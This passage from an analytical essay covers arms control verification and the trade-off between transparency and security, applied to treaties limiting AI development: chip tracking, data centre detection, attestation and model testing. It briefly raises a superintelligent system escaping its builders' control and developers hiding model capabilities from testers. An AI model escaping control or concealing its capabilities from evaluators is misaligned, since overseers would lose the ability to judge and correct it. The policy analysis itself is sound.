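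Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 10 over time, and each values the next period's gains at 90% of this period's. Without a deal, A would attack at once, and the war would leave A with 6 and B with 1, so a deal saves 3. B gives up 0.1 a period to run its programme, which has a 20% chance of success and, if it succeeds, would raise what B can get to 8. A deal without inspectors then works only if A's intelligence has at least a 29% chance of catching the programme each period.

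If the real chance is only 10%, B has to open up. Suppose inspections raise the chance to 60%, but also reveal so much that a war would now leave A with 7 and B with 0.5. A deal is still possible, but it becomes impossible if the inspections raise what A would get from war to 8. The current period of peace is worth 1 to the two states together. After that, A could attack the exposed B, which is worth 7.2 to A today, and B could expel the inspectors and arm, which is worth about 2.1 to B today. These figures add up to about 10.3, so any division of the 10 would leave at least one side wanting to break the deal.

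Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This adds a step to Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war: a suspected state does not let its rival look because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees.

The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, looks like civilian equipment or sits next to other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

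### Missiles banned, armies left alone

Intermediate-range missiles are a good test of the theory because the superpowers failed to limit them in 1980–83 and then banned them in 1987. Satellites could not reliably count the missiles because their launchers were mobile. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. Soviet officials refused, fearing that the Americans would also learn about permitted missiles. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

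In the second round, the Americans asked to monitor only one missile factory. They devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to avoid embarrassment. Under the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

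Attempts between the world wars to limit armies and air forces failed. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so spies could not tell whether a country was complying. Inspectors could have. The Allies had already used inspections in defeated Germany, and France insisted on them for any wider agreement.

Britain opposed inspections because it wanted to look stronger than it was, to a friend as well as to possible enemies. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". France might then doubt Britain's promise, in the 1925 Locarno treaty, to defend it against German attack.

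### What else decides whether states agree

Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials wrote and said. But officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite the danger of spying. Much also depends on perception. Between 1983 and 1987, Soviet leaders came to think that inspections were less dangerous than their own military had claimed.

Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

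Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers another explanation, which concerns timing. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a country makes them more likely. If a state is sure that its rival would cheat, it has no reason to negotiate. When new leaders or a domestic crisis make it less sure, an agreement with intrusive monitoring becomes worth the risk. On this account, each side's uncertainty about the other's politics in 1987 helped produce the INF Treaty. The two explanations are compatible, because upheaval could lead governments to negotiate and the trade-off could then determine what they were able to sign.

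Some governments may not want an agreement at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. John Maurer's essay *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including military advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, but this argument will not persuade a government that expects to win the race outright.

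Their account of Iraq has a similar weakness, in that it explains Saddam's obstruction of inspectors better than it explains the invasion. They argue that, without the trade-off, Saddam would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. That assumes proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington, which is doubtful if President Bush had already decided to remove him.

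### Proving less

States can get around the trade-off by limiting only large objects that a rival can count from outside. The naval treaties of Washington and London capped the number and size of big warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies and newspapers could show how many battleships a country had, while its ammunition stocks and war plans stayed secret. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, but states spent money on other weapons instead. Satellites later let states count missile silos in the same way. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, after a similar American proposal failed in 1964.

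Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive site but allows the host to cover equipment, log off computers or open only a sample of rooms. Inspectors can confirm that the places they saw contained nothing banned, without learning what else the site does. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines managed access with a right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used this right, so its value against a determined cheat is unknown.

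An information barrier gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer without showing them the data behind it. For a nuclear warhead, a detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a sealed computer compares the result with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or red light, so they learn whether the contents have the properties of a warhead but not how it is designed. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built their own, but no treaty has used it to count warheads. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged it. The sensor for the INF Treaty had an easier task, because it only had to tell one type of missile from another.

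A third party that both sides trust could see much more and report only whether a state was complying. The IAEA came close to playing this role in South Africa. But American intelligence penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, and Iran now says attackers could use what inspectors learn. A third party therefore removes the trade-off only if it can keep secrets from the governments that support it.

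These remedies help a state that is willing to prove its compliance but wants to protect other secrets, but they do little for one that benefits from doubt about the thing inspectors are checking. If deterrence by doubt protects an unarmed state, even a flawless information barrier would remove that protection by showing that the state had no warhead. Better technology can therefore ease the transparency-security trade-off without making strategic opacity easier to give up.

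### Counting AI chips and finding data centres

The severity of the trade-off for AI depends on what an agreement limits. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is easier when inspectors can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but its chips may serve commercial customers one day and an intelligence agency the next.

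Most proposals start with chips, because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a state can use alone, such as satellites and customs records, from those that need access to a rival's buildings or changes to its hardware. An agreement that relied only on the first kind would resemble the naval treaties.

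A chip inventory gives a rough upper limit on how much training a country could do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one owner held a million chips, each performing 500 trillion useful operations a second, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations in just over two days.

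New chips are easier to track than old ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already track new chips from the factory to a monitored building. A chip registry would need cooperation more than new technology. But it would not show what the chips were doing or how good their owners' algorithms were, so two countries with equal inventories could have very different models.

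Inspectors must also find the data centres. Satellites can reliably detect those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, detection quickly becomes much harder, and even larger sites might escape notice if a state hid them. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, at the rate assumed above, 10,000 chips could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 23 days.

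Inside a known data centre, inspectors could measure power use or record the traffic between chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether the current flowing to a chip matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This method does not cover undeclared computing elsewhere, which other inspectors would have to find. Both are research projects, and nobody has shown that either method works across a whole data centre whose owner wants to deceive inspectors.

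Small errors in such measurements can hide a lot of computation. A site with 100,000 chips could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors could account for its total use only to within 5%, they could miss about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times the EU threshold. More precise measurements would make cheating harder but reveal more. Daley warns that a series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and how fast a country could mobilise them. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

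Governments could reduce this exposure before any treaty exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other data centres, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

### Checking what the chips did

Chips with secure hardware could produce signed records of their own work, a process called attestation. An inspector could then confirm how much computing a training run used without seeing the model or its data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that specially designed equipment could also verify the number of parameters in a model, the amount of reinforcement learning it received and its scores on agreed tests. These facts would reveal much more about capability than a chip count does.

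Attestation cannot account for chips that lack the equipment for it, and it is not ready for use between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that secure areas on AI chips still need research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could depend on them. Nvidia's H100 already has one to protect customers' data. But China would have to trust an American company's design, and the United States would have to trust that nobody had tampered with chips in China. Information barriers for warheads raise the same problem of trust, but an AI chip is far more complicated than a radiation detector. Baker and colleagues add that states might need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

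Inspectors could instead re-run samples of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check whether they got the same result. If the developer had misreported 10% of the intervals, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one misreported interval. If it had misreported only 1%, the chance would be 18%.

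Re-running can show that a declared model came from the declared data and amount of computing. It cannot reveal an undeclared run unless inspectors can also account for all the chips. It also requires the developer's most valuable secrets, including its code and partly trained models, so Baker and colleagues propose doing the work on small clusters that both sides have physically secured. In 2025 they wrote that still-unsolved problems included building these clusters and detecting data or code designed to mislead inspectors. They found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but noted that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

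An agreed body could also test finished models. Testing is the most direct way to reveal capability, and it is partly in place because the British and American governments already test models. But the United States and China have not set up a joint body with access to unreleased models. Testing one model also cannot rule out that its developer has a stronger one, and Baker and colleagues caution that existing evaluations measure risk only to a limited extent. A developer that has to keep its models below a capability limit has little reason to help testers find everything they can do.

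If governments needed verification soon, they would probably have to rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that low-tech methods would then be critical. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need little new technology and could uncover projects that satellites miss. It is also hard to limit what they reveal, because an engineer who can report a secret training run can usually report how good the model is. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that are narrow in scope and keep reports private. How well these programmes would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

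### The price of exposure in a race to superintelligence

States might accept more exposure if the alternative were dangerous enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race for it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race could provoke a rival to attack before it was too late. The winner might also lose control of a system stronger than any army, or a few people might use it to take over the state that built it.

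They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to winning. In their illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. Even quite poor verification could then be good enough. Because an agreement would be worth so much, they expect states to accept a relatively high risk of revealing sensitive information.

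They also think the trade-off would be fairly mild. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals can see anyway, and it would not yet be part of the wider economy. States could keep it apart from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about agreements on AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

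The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a state gains little by winning. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if certain that its rival had stopped, unless it expected the rival to catch it and respond. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would probably see the payoffs this way, and it would also have more to lose by showing inspectors how close it was to building it.

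Another difficulty is that computing power is becoming a poorer guide to capability. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Two years after an agreement was signed, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit models that would have needed nine times as much computing at signing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such progress, or training spread across many sites, could make control harder. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the problem already exists.

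The parties could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing to fail before other parts of an agreement do. New chips would still come from a few factories, and inspectors could still watch the chips they knew about.

States could also restrict the research that produces better algorithms, but this would be much more intrusive. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and many ideas need them because methods that work on small models often fail on big ones. Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, including full-time auditors inside laboratories, monitoring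 software on researchers' devices, and AI systems that read all of a company's code. The AI systems might report only whether the code broke a rule, much like an information barrier, but inspectors would need proof that the systems had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled them.

### Limits that leave capability in doubt

A complete halt to AI training would be the easiest agreement to reconcile with opacity. If the chips in a building have no power, inspectors can confirm that they are idle without learning anything about the models those chips once trained. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

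Verifying a cap on large training runs would reveal more, including how many chips a state has and how it uses them. But the state could keep its algorithms, model weights and test scores secret, so rivals could verify the cap and remain unsure who was ahead. That secrecy might be enough for a leader that wanted to hide a narrow lead, although in the race models, uncertainty about who is ahead does not always make rivals more careful.

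Such an agreement may not stay compatible with opacity for long. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To set a limit and decide when to lower it, governments need to know how much a developer can do with a given amount of computing. That depends on the algorithms that developers most want to hide. A state with unusually efficient algorithms would benefit from keeping them secret while its rivals agreed to a limit too high to restrain it.

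A cap on capability would avoid this problem by limiting what models can do, however they gained their abilities. But inspectors would have to test each side's strongest systems and be confident that it had no stronger ones, which would end most doubt about how far ahead either side was. A yes-or-no test would help preserve that doubt only if inspectors could not repeat it with different limits. On a scale with 200 possible scores, eight yes-or-no answers can identify the exact score. A rival would learn from even one answer that a model was below the limit, and a state that was behind but hoped to look stronger might not want to admit that.

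Advance notice of large training runs would require less than either cap. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare any run above a set size and let monitors check it, but remain free to continue. This would reduce the danger of surprise while keeping most details secret. He thinks it is most plausible if neither state expects a temporary lead to bring a lasting advantage. A state that believed a few months' lead could give it lasting dominance would be worse off if it announced a run that might secure that lead.
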